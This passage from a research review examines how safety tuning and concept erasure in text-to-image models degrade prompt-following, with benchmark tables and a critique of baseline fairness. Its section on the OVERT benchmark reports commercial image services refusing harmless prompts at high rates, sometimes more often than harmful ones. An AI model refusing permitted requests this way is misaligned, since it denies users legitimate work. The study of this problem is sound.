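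The case against CLIPScore is weaker. CLIPScore ranks the nine models in the table in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.97. CLIPScore did fall with the damage, but a loss of one point corresponds to about four TIFA points, so a serious loss can look negligible. It is less useful for comparing methods with similar scores. SLD and DES tied at 25.5, although SLD scored 2.3 points higher on TIFA.

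Yousaf and colleagues also tried to show that CLIPScore fails to detect damage within individual categories. They sorted DES's images by TIFA question type and found an average CLIPScore of about 0.30 in every category, even food. However, they compared the level of CLIPScore with the *fall* in TIFA. To show that CLIPScore missed the damage to food, they would need the untuned model's CLIPScore on the same prompts. If that was 0.32 for food and 0.30 for everything else, CLIPScore would have fallen only for food and so would have reflected the damage.

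There is better evidence that CLIPScore misjudges individual images. Hu, Liu and colleagues compared TIFA and CLIPScore with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts, and found rank correlations of 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore. A metric can be unreliable on single images and still rank models well, because its errors tend to cancel out over thousands of images.

Recent safety benchmarks still rely on CLIPScore and FID. In SPQR, Alam and colleagues measure prompt-following by dividing a model's CLIPScore by that of Stable Diffusion 3, then combine the result with scores for safety, quality and robustness. If Stable Diffusion 3 scored 30, a one-point loss like DES's would lower the prompt-following component by only 0.03 out of 1, and would usually lower the combined score by even less.

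### Two objects, counts and positions

The ability that declines most varies by method. On TIFA, DES lowered counting by 4.3 points, attributes by 2.2 and spatial relations by 1.2, all less than the drop in its overall score. But AdvUnlearn lowered counting from 63.6 to 44.5 and spatial relations from 52.9 to 41.9.

On GenEval, the most consistent casualty is the ability to draw two different objects in one image. Three teams have tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nudity-removal methods on this benchmark. The third is *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which proposes a method that trains with a reward score and compares it with RECE. Several of the teams' measurements overlap:

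| Model | Tested by | Two objects | Counting | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.4 | Yousaf and colleagues | 34.9 | 36.9 | 73.4 |
| Untuned 1.4 | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 35.1 | 28.1 | 70.7 |
| Untuned 1.4 | *SafeDiffusion-R1* | 39.7 | 31.6 | 74.7 |
| RECE | Yousaf and colleagues | 27.5 | 30.9 | 70.0 |
| RECE | *SafeDiffusion-R1* | 27.0 | 29.7 | 71.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | Yousaf and colleagues | 20.5 | 27.2 | 72.9 |
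| AdvUnlearn | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 19.9 | 25.9 | 64.9 |
| MACE | Yousaf and colleagues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 36.4 |
| MACE | Komaei Koma and colleagues | 24.2 | 23.1 | 54.8 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested 12 methods on GenEval, and ten lost at least 7 points on two-object prompts. RECE and AdvUnlearn lost between 7 and 15 points on these prompts, and teams that tested the same method reported very similar final scores. Performance on single-object prompts mostly held up. A typical damaged model can still draw a bench or a giraffe, but when the prompt asks for both, it leaves one out or draws it unrecognizably more often than the original model does.

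The counting results are less reliable because the teams' scores for the untuned model range from 28.1 to 36.9. Random seeds alone are unlikely to explain this gap, so the teams probably used different sampling or scoring settings. AdvUnlearn's counting scores are close, at 27.2 and 25.9, but compared with each team's untuned score, the losses are 9.7 and 2.2 points. TIFA and T2I-CompBench++ give clearer evidence that AdvUnlearn weakened counting. Both teams found that it roughly halved the numeracy score on T2I-CompBench++, from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.23.

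The two teams' results for MACE differ too much to give a reliable estimate of its performance loss. The teams may have used different trained versions.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores close to zero on GenEval's position category, so a change of a few images can make a large percentage difference. Komaei Koma and colleagues report a 15.4% relative loss for ACE, an erasure method, but this is only two images out of 400. Yousaf and colleagues left out this category and the one that asks for two objects in two different colours because the untuned model does so badly on both.

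T2I-CompBench++ gives partial credit, which leaves more room for a measurable fall in scores. Komaei Koma and colleagues used it to test 17 versions of nudity-removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, after removing prompts that mention nudity. Four of them (AdvUnlearn, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff) lost 37% to 84% of the average score, which would distort an overall average, so the table shows the mean of the other 13.

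| Ability | Untuned 1.4 | Mean of 13 methods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the image plane | 0.117 | 0.089 | −24% |
| Colours | 0.357 | 0.312 | −13% |
| Textures | 0.397 | 0.361 | −9% |
| Positions in depth | 0.299 | 0.279 | −7% |
| Numbers of objects | 0.449 | 0.421 | −6% |
| Complex prompts | 0.313 | 0.295 | −6% |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.308 | 0.304 | −1% |
| Shapes | 0.326 | 0.350 | +7% |

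Scores for positions in the image plane fell the most in relative terms, but the absolute drop of 0.028 was smaller than the 0.045 drop for colours. The strongest evidence for a spatial loss is that 12 of the 13 methods scored below the untuned model on position.

Shapes and non-spatial relations may be less robust to safety tuning than they appear. Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that shapes hold up well because most methods scored higher on them than the untuned model did. But they put the untuned model's shape score at 0.326, while Yousaf and colleagues measured it at 0.38. Nearly all of the gains disappear against the higher baseline, so the lower one was probably too low. Scores for non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, may be stable because of the metric, since Yousaf and colleagues label that column "CLIPScore". EraseDiff lost at least 95% of its colour,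 shape and texture scores but kept almost two-thirds of its non-spatial score.

Losses can be larger on long prompts. Yousaf and colleagues tested models on 100 harmless prompts from DPG-Bench, averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The untuned model scored 56.1, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES therefore scored about a fifth lower than the untuned model, compared with 6.2% lower on TIFA, whose prompts average about ten words. The sample is small, but a drop of more than 11 points is probably too large to be chance.

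### Methods that avoid most of the loss

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and preserving composition, but their own results include clear exceptions. They measure erasure by the success rate on 200 I2P prompts that tend to produce nudity.

| Method | Erasure | T2I-CompBench++ change | GenEval change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% |
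| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | – |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% |
| FMN | 32.0% | −3.5% | −5.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −10.2% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% |

SPM fits the proposed trade-off between erasure and composition, since it preserved composition but removed nudity on only 59% of the prompts. ACE removed nearly all nudity with almost no measured loss of composition, which doesn't fit the trade-off. FMN erased nudity poorly and still weakened composition somewhat. Among methods that erase equally well, the loss of composition ranges from almost none to total, so most of it must come from how each method works.

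But these methods may not be equally safe against deliberate attacks. All of the erasure figures come from ordinary prompts, whereas AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training to withstand prompts optimized to defeat it. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests, 18.1% of attacks and unsafe prompts succeeded against RECE, but only 0.4% succeeded against AdvUnlearn. Part of AdvUnlearn's damage may come from making it this robust. DES weakens this explanation, since only 1.0% succeeded against it and it lost far less on TIFA.

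UCE's score rose slightly on T2I-CompBench++ but fell from 35.1% to 26.8% on GenEval's two-object prompts. A single average could therefore suggest either improvement or decline, depending on the benchmark.

### Does "semantic collapse" explain the losses?

Yousaf and colleagues propose that safety tuning damages composition by disturbing the prompt embeddings, an effect they call semantic collapse. If "two dogs" and "three dogs" receive almost the same embedding, the denoiser gets little information about how many dogs the user asked for.

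They measure this with two quantities. The embedding spread is the average squared distance of prompt embeddings from their mean:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2,\qquad R_s=\frac{S_{\text{tuned}}}{S_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, $\bar z$ is the mean embedding, and $B$ is the number of prompts. The spread ratio $R_s$ is below 1 if tuning has pulled the embeddings closer together. Because the embeddings have length 1, $S$ equals 1 minus their average cosine similarity. If that average were 0.5 in the base model, a spread ratio of 0.8 would mean tuning had raised it to 0.6.

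The other quantity, neighbour overlap, compares each prompt's $K$ most similar prompts before and after tuning. It is the number of prompts that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. With $K=5$ and three prompts in common, the overlap is $3/(5+5-3)\approx0.43$. An overlap of 1 means that each prompt has kept all its neighbours.

DES had a higher spread ratio than AdvUnlearn (0.80 versus 0.71) and a higher TIFA score (71.6 versus 63.1). With DES, TIFA categories with lower spread ratios tended to have larger falls in score (correlation −0.86), as did those with less neighbour overlap (−0.90). Food had the lowest spread ratio (0.68) and the largest fall.

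These correlations rest on only the eleven categories listed in the published results. If the categories were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.86 would run from about −0.54 to −0.96, but they are not, because a single prompt often contributes questions to several of them. Food is also an extreme case that could strengthen the correlation on its own, and the score for materials, another category in the supposed collapse region, depends on only 209 questions.

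The comparison between methods has even fewer data points, and neighbour overlap does not explain its main result. DES and AdvUnlearn have nearly the same overlap, 0.52 and 0.50, but differ by 8.5 points on TIFA. The spread ratio does differ between them, but so might almost any measure of how much tuning changed the encoder. A method that changes the encoder more will tend to have more contraction and more errors, even if contraction does not cause the errors.

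The measurements may also miss some of what the denoiser receives. Alam and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion's text encoder as passing on a matrix with a vector for each token, whereas the spread formula treats each prompt as a single vector. Two prompts could have similar single vectors but still differ in the token vectors for "two" and "three".

The best causal evidence comes from Yousaf and colleagues, who added a penalty for contraction to DES's training. TIFA rose from 71.6 to 74.5, while average ASR barely changed, from 1.0% to 1.1%. This suggests that preserving the spread helps, although the penalty may also have kept the encoder closer to the original in other ways. Their full method, SAGE, adds a term to preserve local similarities. It lost only 0.9 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 3.4 on version 2.1, slightly more than AlignGuard did.

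Semantic collapse may explain some of the damage from text-encoder tuning, but it can't be the general cause. Yousaf and colleagues classify MACE and STEREO as methods that change the denoiser and not the text encoder. An unchanged encoder has a spread ratio and a neighbour overlap of exactly 1, yet TIFA scores fell 18.0% with MACE and 8.4% with STEREO. A similar distortion could occur in the denoiser layers that process the prompt, but these measurements would not detect it. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply directly to approaches that leave the text embeddings unchanged, and that fine-tuning the denoiser is a separate matter.

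### What carries over to preference tuning

AlignGuard trains the denoiser, so semantic collapse in the text encoder cannot explain its loss of 3.2 points. A more likely cause is the mismatch between unsafe captions and their preferred images, which would fit AlignGuard's clear losses in objects, activities and attributes. Interference between the preferred and rejected images could also contribute. Neither explanation has been tested directly on TIFA.

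The warning about FID applies to any kind of safety tuning, because the metric ignores the prompt. The relation between CLIPScore and TIFA may also hold for other kinds of tuning. DES lost 1.0 points of CLIPScore and 4.7 of TIFA, and AlignGuard lost 0.86 and 3.2. The teams probably used different CLIP models, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it is a reason to take a CLIPScore loss of about one point seriously. AlignGuard lost more CLIPScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it could have lost more in composition there too.

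The average loss across erasure methods can't predict how much a preference-tuned model will lose, because losses range from none to collapse even among methods with the same base model and target. Preference tuning also gives the model a safe picture to imitate, which many erasure methods do not. On the other hand, AlignGuard targets many kinds of harm, while most erasure tests cover only nudity.

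*SafeDiffusion-R1* is closer to preference tuning, because it trains the model towards higher-scoring images instead of erasing a concept. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained only on nudity prompts, its overall GenEval score rose from 42.1 to 44.1. Its score rose from 39.7 to 43.9 on two-object prompts and from 31.6 to 35.0 on counting. These gains are small and could be due to chance, but they make a large loss unlikely. Adding GenEval prompts to the training raised the overall score to 47.8, mostly because the model had practised on the kind of prompt used in the test, but counting fell slightly, to 30.0.

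The two-object problem is the erasure result that most needs testing on preference-tuned models. Any tuning that disturbs the denoiser's shared weights could make a model fail to combine objects, and AlignGuard's lower TIFA score for objects is consistent with this. But TIFA averages over all kinds of prompts, so a model could lose much of its ability to draw two objects together while its overall score fell by only a few points. Running GenEval's 99 two-object prompts on AlignGuard, DUO, T2I-SPO and the untuned model with the same seeds would show whether this happens.

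## Which harmless prompts suffer most?

An average over ordinary prompts can hide a large drop in performance on a few of them. Suppose a model passes a prompt-following test on 80% of prompts, and 2% of the prompts lie close to unsafe content. If safety tuning lowers the pass rate by 30 points on that 2% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls by only $0.02\times30=0.6$ points. With 10,000 prompts and one image each, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.57 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. A test of only the 200 prompts close to unsafe content would show a fall from 80% to 50%, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is far too large a fall to be due to chance.

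### What the prompts at risk have in common

A harmless prompt is at risk when a faithful picture of it would resemble images the model learned to avoid. Classical nudes, breastfeeding, medical illustrations and swimwear all involve bare skin. A chef's knife looks the same in a kitchen as in an attack, and spilled wine or red paint can look like blood. A painting of a historical battle shows violence, but for a purpose most viewers accept.

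Liu and colleagues distinguish kitchen knives from knives used to threaten, but AlignGuard's training data contains little that would teach a model this difference. "Knife", "blood" and "scar" are among its harmful concepts. Every unsafe caption must include the concept word, used in its offensive sense if it also has a harmless one. For "gun", the instructions give "Cheerful kids playing with their fake guns" as an example of a bad caption. Because the rewriting step forbids even synonyms, few of the cleaned captions are likely to mention a knife. "Knife" therefore appears mostly in prompts whose preferred image has no knife, and AlignGuard's second loss term, which protects cleaned captions, does little for kitchen scenes. The same could happen to Halloween pictures, since "zombie" and "monster" are also on the list.

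Ruan and colleagues use Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a painting from about 1510 of a reclining nude goddess, to illustrate the problem. A model trained only for safety may respond to a request for this picture with a crude, censored version. They offer this as a motivating example, not a measured result.

Their own method, T2I-SPO, only partly solves this problem. Its safety cost depends on the image alone, so a nude in a museum and a nude in pornography can receive the same cost. Suppose a faithful *Sleeping Venus* has a quality score of 21 and a safety cost of 2, while a clothed version has a quality score of 20 and a safety cost of −6. At the default $\lambda=0.15$, the combined score is $21-0.15\times2=20.7$ for the faithful version and $20+0.15\times6=20.9$ for the clothed one, so training would favour the clothed version. At $\lambda=0.05$, the scores are 20.9 and 20.3, so training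 would favour the faithful version.

Safety tests can also give a model a better score for covering harmless skin. Ruan and colleagues count the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects in images from I2P's sexual prompts, including feet, bellies and armpits. The total fell from 485 for the untuned model to 43 for T2I-SPO, and detections of feet, bellies and armpits fell from 275 to 39. Covering these parts may be reasonable for sexual prompts, but if the model did the same for a prompt about a swimmer on a beach, it would draw the wrong clothes.

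### Erasure damages neighbouring concepts

Studies of concept erasure give the clearest measurements of damage concentrated on particular prompts. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods that remove or suppress concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each target concept, they chose the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP. They generated ten images of each word from a simple prompt, such as "a photo of doll", and measured how often the images showed the named thing.

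The table gives results for models meant to avoid generating nudity, violence and disturbing content. FID and ImageReward are measured on images generated from 30,000 COCO captions, and "unsafe images" is the share of images from unsafe prompts that still show the unwanted content.

| Method | Unsafe images | FID | ImageReward | Related words drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5 | 64.7% | 13.2 | 0.17 | 60.9% |
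| UCE | 60.3% | 14.0 | 0.19 | 57.1% |
| SLD | 33.9% | 17.8 | 0.11 | 54.1% |
| AC | 43.8% | 16.4 | 0.12 | 45.3% |
| Receler | 27.2% | 15.9 | −0.07 | 32.7% |
| MACE | 34.4% | 22.2 | −1.40 | 13.3% |
| ESD | 34.3% | 15.7 | −0.28 | 12.4% |
| SA | 32.7% | 53.4 | −0.78 | 9.7% |

After ESD, the model drew only 12.4% of the related words correctly, a fall of four-fifths, though its FID was only 2.5 points worse than the untuned model's. SLD has a worse FID but kept most of the related words, so choosing between the two methods by FID would favour the one that did more damage to those words. ESD's ImageReward score also fell, so some of the damage reached ordinary captions.

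SLD and ESD left almost the same share of unsafe images, but SLD drew related words more than four times as often. Protecting against unsafe content therefore doesn't require losing as many related words as ESD did. UCE preserved related words even better than SLD, but it removed almost nothing.

Some of the affected words are hard to predict. Before ESD removed the unsafe concepts, the model drew "baby" and "doll" correctly in all ten images of each, and "machine" in eight. Afterward, it drew none of the three correctly in any image. CLIP places "machine" near the removed concepts, which few people would guess. Yousaf and colleagues found a similarly unexpected large loss on food prompts with DES. A hand-written list of prompts such as kitchen knives and classical nudes would miss these cases, so a good test also needs words chosen for their closeness to the removed concepts in the model's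 own representation.

*Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) tests neighbouring concepts separately from unrelated ones. After the erasure method Receler removed "cat" from Stable Diffusion, a CLIP classifier recognised only 27% of the images of tigers, down from 100%, but still recognised all the images of houses and hot-air balloons. With ESD, it recognised 94% of the tigers but only 42% of the panthers, down from 84%. A test with one prompt about big cats for every 99 about houses would show almost no harm from either method.

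In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage to other concepts varies with their closeness to the erased one. They built 5,056 prompts from 79 everyday objects and combinations of size, colour and material, such as "a small red wooden car". They erased some of these concepts with six methods and checked whether the models could still draw the rest. Accuracy on the concepts to be kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, and was lowest for those closest to the erased one. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, the models failed to draw a blue chair, whichever method was used.

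These losses are far larger than the 1.5 points RECE lost on TIFA when it was used to remove nudity, even though RECE is one of the six methods. The most likely reason is that Saha and colleagues erased everyday objects and then tested the models on other everyday objects. The measured damage depends heavily on how close the test prompts are to what was removed.

Erasure can also move a property from one object to another. Saha and colleagues prompted models for pairs such as a wooden bench and a bird, where the bench was the erased object. After erasure, one model drew a wooden bird. The untuned model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of images, compared with 52% to 61% after erasure.

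### How often filtered services refuse harmless prompts

Commercial image services usually add filters that block prompts or images. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such systems refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a problem known as over-refusal. One of its prompts asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

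A language model wrote the prompts and screened out harmful ones. When people checked 100 prompts per category, they found that in every category more than 92% of the prompts the model had accepted were harmless. Cheng and colleagues then kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so the refusal rates apply to deliberately difficult prompts, not to everything a user might ask for. The main test used 200 prompts in each of nine categories, or 100 per category for the web version of DALL-E 3.

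| System | All nine categories | Sexual content | Violence | Illegal activities | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DALL-E 3, developer access | 18.5% | 34.0% | 15.0% | 42.5% | 11.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 13.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 72.5% | 34.5% |
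| DALL-E 3, web version | 51.7% | 36.5% | 34.0% | 74.0% | 28.0% |

Even among these difficult prompts, refusal rates varied widely by topic. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyrighted material. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Caution alone does not explain every refusal, however, because on illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and the web version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. In one pair, the refused prompt was for a video game about heroin smuggling, and the accepted one was for a realistic scene of smugglers planning their routes.

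These figures don't directly measure the effects of preference tuning, because Cheng and colleagues excluded models fine-tuned for safety. Their main measure, the refusal rate, would not suit such models either. It counts errors and blocked images, but a preference-tuned model normally returns some picture. The model could draw something else whenever a prompt asked for a kitchen knife and still have a refusal rate of zero.

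Cheng and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48% to 2%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Many of the additional images therefore probably did not show what the original prompts asked for.

### Images of women and of particular groups

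Safety tuning with AlignGuard could change harmless images of women more than those of men if the rejected images in its training data show women's bodies more often. The three sexual prompts that Liu and colleagues print as examples all describe women, but they may not represent the rest. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ruan and colleagues give separate harmless-prompt scores for images of women and men. Testing matched prompts, such as a woman and a man swimming in the same pool, would show whether there is a difference.

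The boundary benchmarks provide little evidence about which human groups are affected most. Saha and colleagues left out the "person" category. The five systems refused between 0% and 34.5% of OVERT's discrimination prompts, which mention many human groups. Harmless prompts about human groups can therefore trigger refusals, but these rates cover all the groups together.

### The missing test for preference-tuned models

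Moon, Saha, Cheng and their colleagues did not include a preference-tuned model in any of their boundary tests. Liu, Ruan and their colleagues tested such models on harmless prompts, but did not choose those prompts for their closeness to unsafe content. It is therefore still unknown how well AlignGuard and T2I-SPO draw a surgeon, a breastfeeding mother or a chef with a knife.

I2P comes close to being such a test by accident. Its prompts are supposed to be unsafe, but Moon and colleagues point out that Q16 classified only 37.2% of the images made from them as inappropriate, so most of the prompts may be borderline or harmless in practice. Ruan and colleagues found that AlignGuard's PickScore fell by 0.62 on I2P, from 19.56 to 18.94, and by 0.2 to 0.5 on their three sets of harmless prompts.

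The larger loss on I2P could reflect extra damage to harmless prompts near the boundary, but it could also come from the unsafe prompts, where the model is supposed to depart from the request. About 35% of the untuned model's images were flagged as inappropriate. If AlignGuard's PickScore fell by 0.4 points on the other 65%, much as it did on ordinary prompts, a drop of about 1.0 on the flagged 35% would explain the whole I2P loss. Comparing PickScores only on prompts whose untuned images passed the classifiers would help separate the two effects.

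Patel and colleagues' celebrity test is still the best direct evidence that preference losses can degrade images for some harmless prompts much more than for others. In that test, other celebrities became much harder to recognize, while images for prompts that named nobody hardly changed.

Violence and nudity are much broader subjects than one person's face, so removing them could worsen the images for more harmless prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* trained a model with a safety reward on prompts about nudity, and the share of inappropriate images also fell for hate, violence and illegal activities. Images for harmless prompts near those other subjects could therefore change too. The paper checked harmless images on COCO and GenEval, which would probably miss such changes.

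Researchers already have much of what they need to test which harmless prompts suffer most. They could run the untuned model, AlignGuard and T2I-SPO on OVERT's harmless prompts with the same seeds, then ask a visual question answering model whether each image contains what the prompt names. They would also need to check the images for harmful content, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful image, which a tuned model should change. A majority of three AI judges considered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images harmful for 10.8% of OVERT's harmless prompts. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that could make the comparison easier to repeat. The library already measures how well twelve unlearning methods retain concepts they weren't meant to remove, and researchers can add new methods and metrics without changing its core.

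## Are the published trade-off comparisons fair?

A safety method can look good in a comparison because it preserves quality well or because the other methods did badly. Most papers report one row of results per method, and those results depend on what the method was trained on, how strongly it was applied and which metrics were chosen. These choices mainly affect the ranking of methods. AlignGuard's loss of 1.20 CLIPScore points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is measured against the untuned model, so it doesn't depend on how well the other methods did.

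### Baselines trained on seven category names

Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on prompts and images covering 723 harmful concepts. In the same comparison, SLD, UCE and ESD-u (the version of ESD meant for broad removal) received only the names of seven categories, such as "hate" and "illegal". Liu and colleagues explain that they tried the full list first and that all the baselines collapsed. Their supplement gives both sets of results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

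| Method | Training input | IP, CoProV2 | IP, I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.51 | 0.36 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 names | 0.27 | 0.19 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| SLD | 723 concepts | 0.28 | 0.20 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 7 names | 0.22 | 0.25 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD-u | 723 concepts | 0.10 | 0.18 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 names | 0.33 | 0.30 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
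| UCE | 723 concepts | 0.02 | 0.25 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | Prompts and images for 723 concepts | 0.07 | 0.11 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

UCE and ESD-u collapsed, and using them as the main baselines would have made AlignGuard look even better, so Liu and colleagues have a reasonable case for calling the seven-name setup "the fairest". But SLD did not collapse. With all 723 concepts, it had a slightly higher CLIPScore than AlignGuard but was far less safe.

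The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues tested no list lengths between 7 and 723. They write that existing methods lose performance with more than 100 erased concepts, which is a reason to try somewhat fewer, such as 70, with ten from each category. Category names are also poor substitutes for the concepts they cover. "Illegal" does not describe anything visible, so a method that erases by name has little to erase, whereas "blood" and "knife" refer to things a model can draw. A UCE model trained on 70 well-chosen words might be much safer than the seven-name version without collapsing.

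Liu and colleagues also gave each method the same amount of computation. This does not help UCE much, because UCE calculates its new weights directly from an equation, so improving it requires better inputs rather than a longer run.

In a fair comparison, researchers would tune the baselines as carefully as the proposed method. For UCE and ESD-u, this means trying several list lengths and editing strengths. It also means supplying harmless prompts to preserve, since AlignGuard has a loss term for its cleaned captions. The researchers would choose settings on one set of safe and unsafe prompts and report results on another.

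Liu and colleagues tested SLD only at its medium strength, although strength is the obvious setting to vary. *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the SC-DPO version of T2I-SPO, also tested the strong setting. On I2P's sexual prompts, the strong setting lowered SLD's IP from 17.0% to 11.9%, close to AlignGuard's 10.5%. It also lowered SLD's CLIPScore on COCO captions from 25.8 to 25.0, compared with 25.7 for AlignGuard. AlignGuard still has the better CLIPScore at similar safety, but SLD has a slightly better FID (21.3 against 22.3). The two methods are much closer here than in Liu and colleagues' table.

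None of these baselines uses AlignGuard's training images. A supervised fine-tuning baseline could use them by training the model to produce the safe image for the unsafe caption and ignoring the rejected image. *SafeDiffusion-R1* compares its own method with supervised fine-tuning and reports that its method is safer. The same baseline for AlignGuard would show how much of the benefit comes from the preference loss and how much from having thousands of safe images.

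AlignGuard's safety lead also depends on the test prompts. CoProV2's test prompts come from the same concept list and language-model instructions as AlignGuard's training prompts. On them, AlignGuard's IP is 0.15 lower than the next-safest baseline's. The lead shrinks to 0.08 on I2P and 0.05 on Unsafe Diffusion, a set of 932 prompts written by people. AlignGuard is the safest of the four on all three sets, but the size of its lead on CoProV2 is partly due to its training on similar prompts.

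### An uneven comparison with DUO

Of the methods in these tests, DUO is the most similar to AlignGuard because it also uses preference pairs. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, saying that it could not be trained on multiple categories. In the supplement, they compare the full AlignGuard model, merged from seven LoRAs, with two DUO models, one trained against violence and the other against nudity.

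But Park and colleagues had already merged four DUO LoRAs to make their violence model. Someone could have trained a DUO LoRA for each of AlignGuard's categories and merged them, perhaps with AlignGuard's own procedure.

The LoRAs that Liu and colleagues tested before merging allow a more even comparison. Across all seven categories of CoProV2 prompts, AlignGuard's violence LoRA had an average IP of 0.17, against 0.24 for DUO's violence model. AlignGuard's sexual-content LoRA had an IP of 0.20, against 0.37 for DUO's nudity model. AlignGuard is still safer in both cases, but the gap is smaller than with its full model, which had an IP of 0.07. The paper gives no FID or CLIPScore for the separate LoRAs, so we can't tell whether they also do less damage to harmless images.

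The paper also omits these scores for a single LoRA trained on all seven categories. Liu and colleagues rejected that version because it was less safe, with an IP of 0.16 to 0.22 depending on the category. Its CLIPScore would still help separate the damage done by safety training from the damage done by merging seven sets of weights, because a single LoRA needs no merging.

### One setting per method cannot settle a trade-off

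If one method is both safer than another and better at drawing harmless prompts, it dominates the other and there is no trade-off between them. In Liu and colleagues' main table, AlignGuard dominates all three baselines in the form they tested. Methods are harder to compare when one is safer and the other has better images. For example, AlignGuard is safer than DUO's nudity model, with an IP of 0.07 against 0.37, but has a lower CLIPScore, 32.32 against 33.38. DUO may preserve harmless images better, or it may have changed the original model less.

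To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the methods at the same level of safety. Nearly every method has a setting that makes this possible. DUO has $\beta$, which Park and colleagues varied to plot a curve. T2I-SPO has $\lambda$, and SLD has its guidance strength. Researchers can also scale a LoRA after training by replacing the weights $W+\Delta W$ with $W+s\,\Delta W$, where $s=0$ gives the untuned model and $s=1$ the fully tuned one. Testing five or six values of $s$ would produce a trade-off curve without further training.

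Papers on language models more often show results across a range of trade-offs. *BSO* (2026) plots safety against helpfulness and varies the weight of its safety penalty. A small penalty left too many unsafe answers, while a large one made answers less helpful. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) compares the whole set of trade-offs each method can reach, partly by hypervolume. With two measures, hypervolume is the area between a method's results and a chosen reference point that is worse on both. A larger area means the method offers better combinations of the two.

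### A frontier from AlignGuard's ablations

Liu and colleagues' tests of merging methods for AlignGuard give several points on a trade-off curve, although the paper does not plot one. The curve runs from the untuned model (IP 0.51, CLIPScore 33.52) through Model Soups (IP 0.14, CLIPScore 33.40) to the published Co-Merge version (IP 0.07, CLIPScore 32.32). TIES is not on the curve because it is worse than Co-Merge on safety, FID and CLIPScore.

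The table lists the results that are undominated on IP and CLIPScore, from least safe to safest. The last row comes from changing the LoRA rank instead of the merging method.

| Change | Fall in IP | CLIPScore lost | Rise in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model to Model Soups | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Model Soups to Co-Merge with 10 prompts | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Co-Merge with 10 prompts to 100 prompts | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
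| Rank 4 to rank 8 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2.46 |

Model Soups provides 84% of the published model's safety gain with 10% of its CLIPScore loss. By these measures, most of the safety gain therefore comes with little loss, and the remaining 16% of the gain accounts for 90% of the loss. Testing on COCO captions could easily miss losses on harmless prompts near unsafe content, so this finding applies only to everyday scenes.

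The published model doesn't even look like a good choice among AlignGuard's own variants. Imagine a system that sends each prompt at random to one of two models. Its average IP and CLIPScore lie on the straight line between theirs. If 80% of prompts went to the rank-4 model merged with 10 prompts and 20% to the rank-8 model, IP would be 0.07, the same as the published model's. CLIPScore would be

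$$0.8\times33.35+0.2\times31.91=33.06$$

which is 0.74 points higher.

The same averaging can be used to compare AlignGuard roughly with the baselines at equal safety. To match ESD-u's IP of 0.22, a system would send 78% of prompts to the Model Soups version and the rest to the untuned model. Its CLIPScore would be 33.43, against 29.61 for ESD-u. At SLD's IP of 0.27, it would score 33.44, against 32.24 for SLD. This lead of 1.20 is much larger than the 0.08 lead AlignGuard has over SLD in Liu and colleagues' table, which doesn't compare them at equal safety.

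Comparing the methods at unequal safety levels therefore made AlignGuard look worse than it should have. But this calculation uses the test results to pick the best of several AlignGuard settings, while each baseline has only one or two. SLD might do better if its best setting were also picked from several.

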